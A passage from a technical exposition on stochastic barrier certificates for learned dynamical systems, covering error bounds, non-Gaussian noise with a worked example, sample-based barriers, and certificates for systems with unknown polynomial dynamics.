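With exact bounds, β grows only with the square of ρ, because the system's pull towards zero compensates for small errors. With (d), the error adds to an existing gap.

Finding a valid ρ is much harder than using it. Test data gives the error only at the tested states, so bounding the error between them also requires a limit on how fast it can change. If the error changes by at most K per unit of distance and every state lies within a distance h of a tested one, then the largest measured error plus Kh is a valid ρ. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and noise makes each measurement inexact. Gaussian process regression can supply error bounds from noisy data, but they hold only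 with a certain confidence and under assumptions about how smooth the true dynamics are.

### When the noise is not Gaussian

The polynomial program uses only the moments of the noise. A quadratic barrier needs just the mean and covariance, so it remains valid for any noise with the same mean and covariance. A barrier of degree 4 also depends on the third and fourth moments, and a wrong assumption about those can make its guarantee false.

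Suppose the noise in the worked example is instead zero except for a jump of 2 in either direction, with total probability 0.0025 per step. Its mean is still zero and its standard deviation still 0.1, but every jump takes the system out of the safe set, so the true probability of staying safe for ten steps is 0.975. With exact bounds on the network, the barrier x² guarantees 0.89, which is still correct. The barrier x⁴ guaranteed 0.99 under Gaussian noise, which is now false. A barrier with a weaker guarantee can therefore be the safer choice when nobody has checked the tails of the noise.

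If the distribution is unknown but can be sampled, the sample-based method of Mathiesen and colleagues for piecewise-linear barriers avoids moments altogether. Its safety margin, ν, limits the rise in B to β − ν for every sample. If new noise breaks this limit with probability at most ε and B never exceeds M, the average of B after the step is at most

(1 − ε)(B(x) + β − ν) + εM

which is no more than B(x) + β as long as ν ≥ εM/(1 − ε). The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the required confidence, whereas methods based on sample averages need a number proportional to 1 divided by the permitted chance of error. For a chance of one in a billion, the two factors are about 21 and a billion. The cap M rules out ordinary polynomials, which are unbounded. And since β must be at least ν, the margin costs at least Nν over N steps, so long horizons need a very small ε and many more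 samples.

### When the dynamics are unknown

In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) deal with uncertain dynamics by sampling possible systems. They assume the dynamics are polynomial, with a prior distribution over the unknown coefficients. They use a Markov chain method to draw sets of coefficients that fit noisy measurements of the system's output. They then use sum-of-squares programming to find one barrier for some of these sampled systems, and test it on a separate group of samples.

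The test gives a statistical guarantee. For instance, if a barrier passes on 300 independent samples, the chance that it fails on another system from the same distribution is below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee applies to the real system only if the prior and the form of the equations are right. The method also assumes that noise affects the measurements but not the motion, so it proves that the state stays in a set forever rather than for N steps.

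For network models, one could train several networks on the same data and require the growth condition to hold under each network's linear bounds. No one seems to have tried this, and the program would grow in proportion to the number of networks. Differences between the networks would reveal some of the uncertainty, but the networks could all make the same mistake in states the data never covered.
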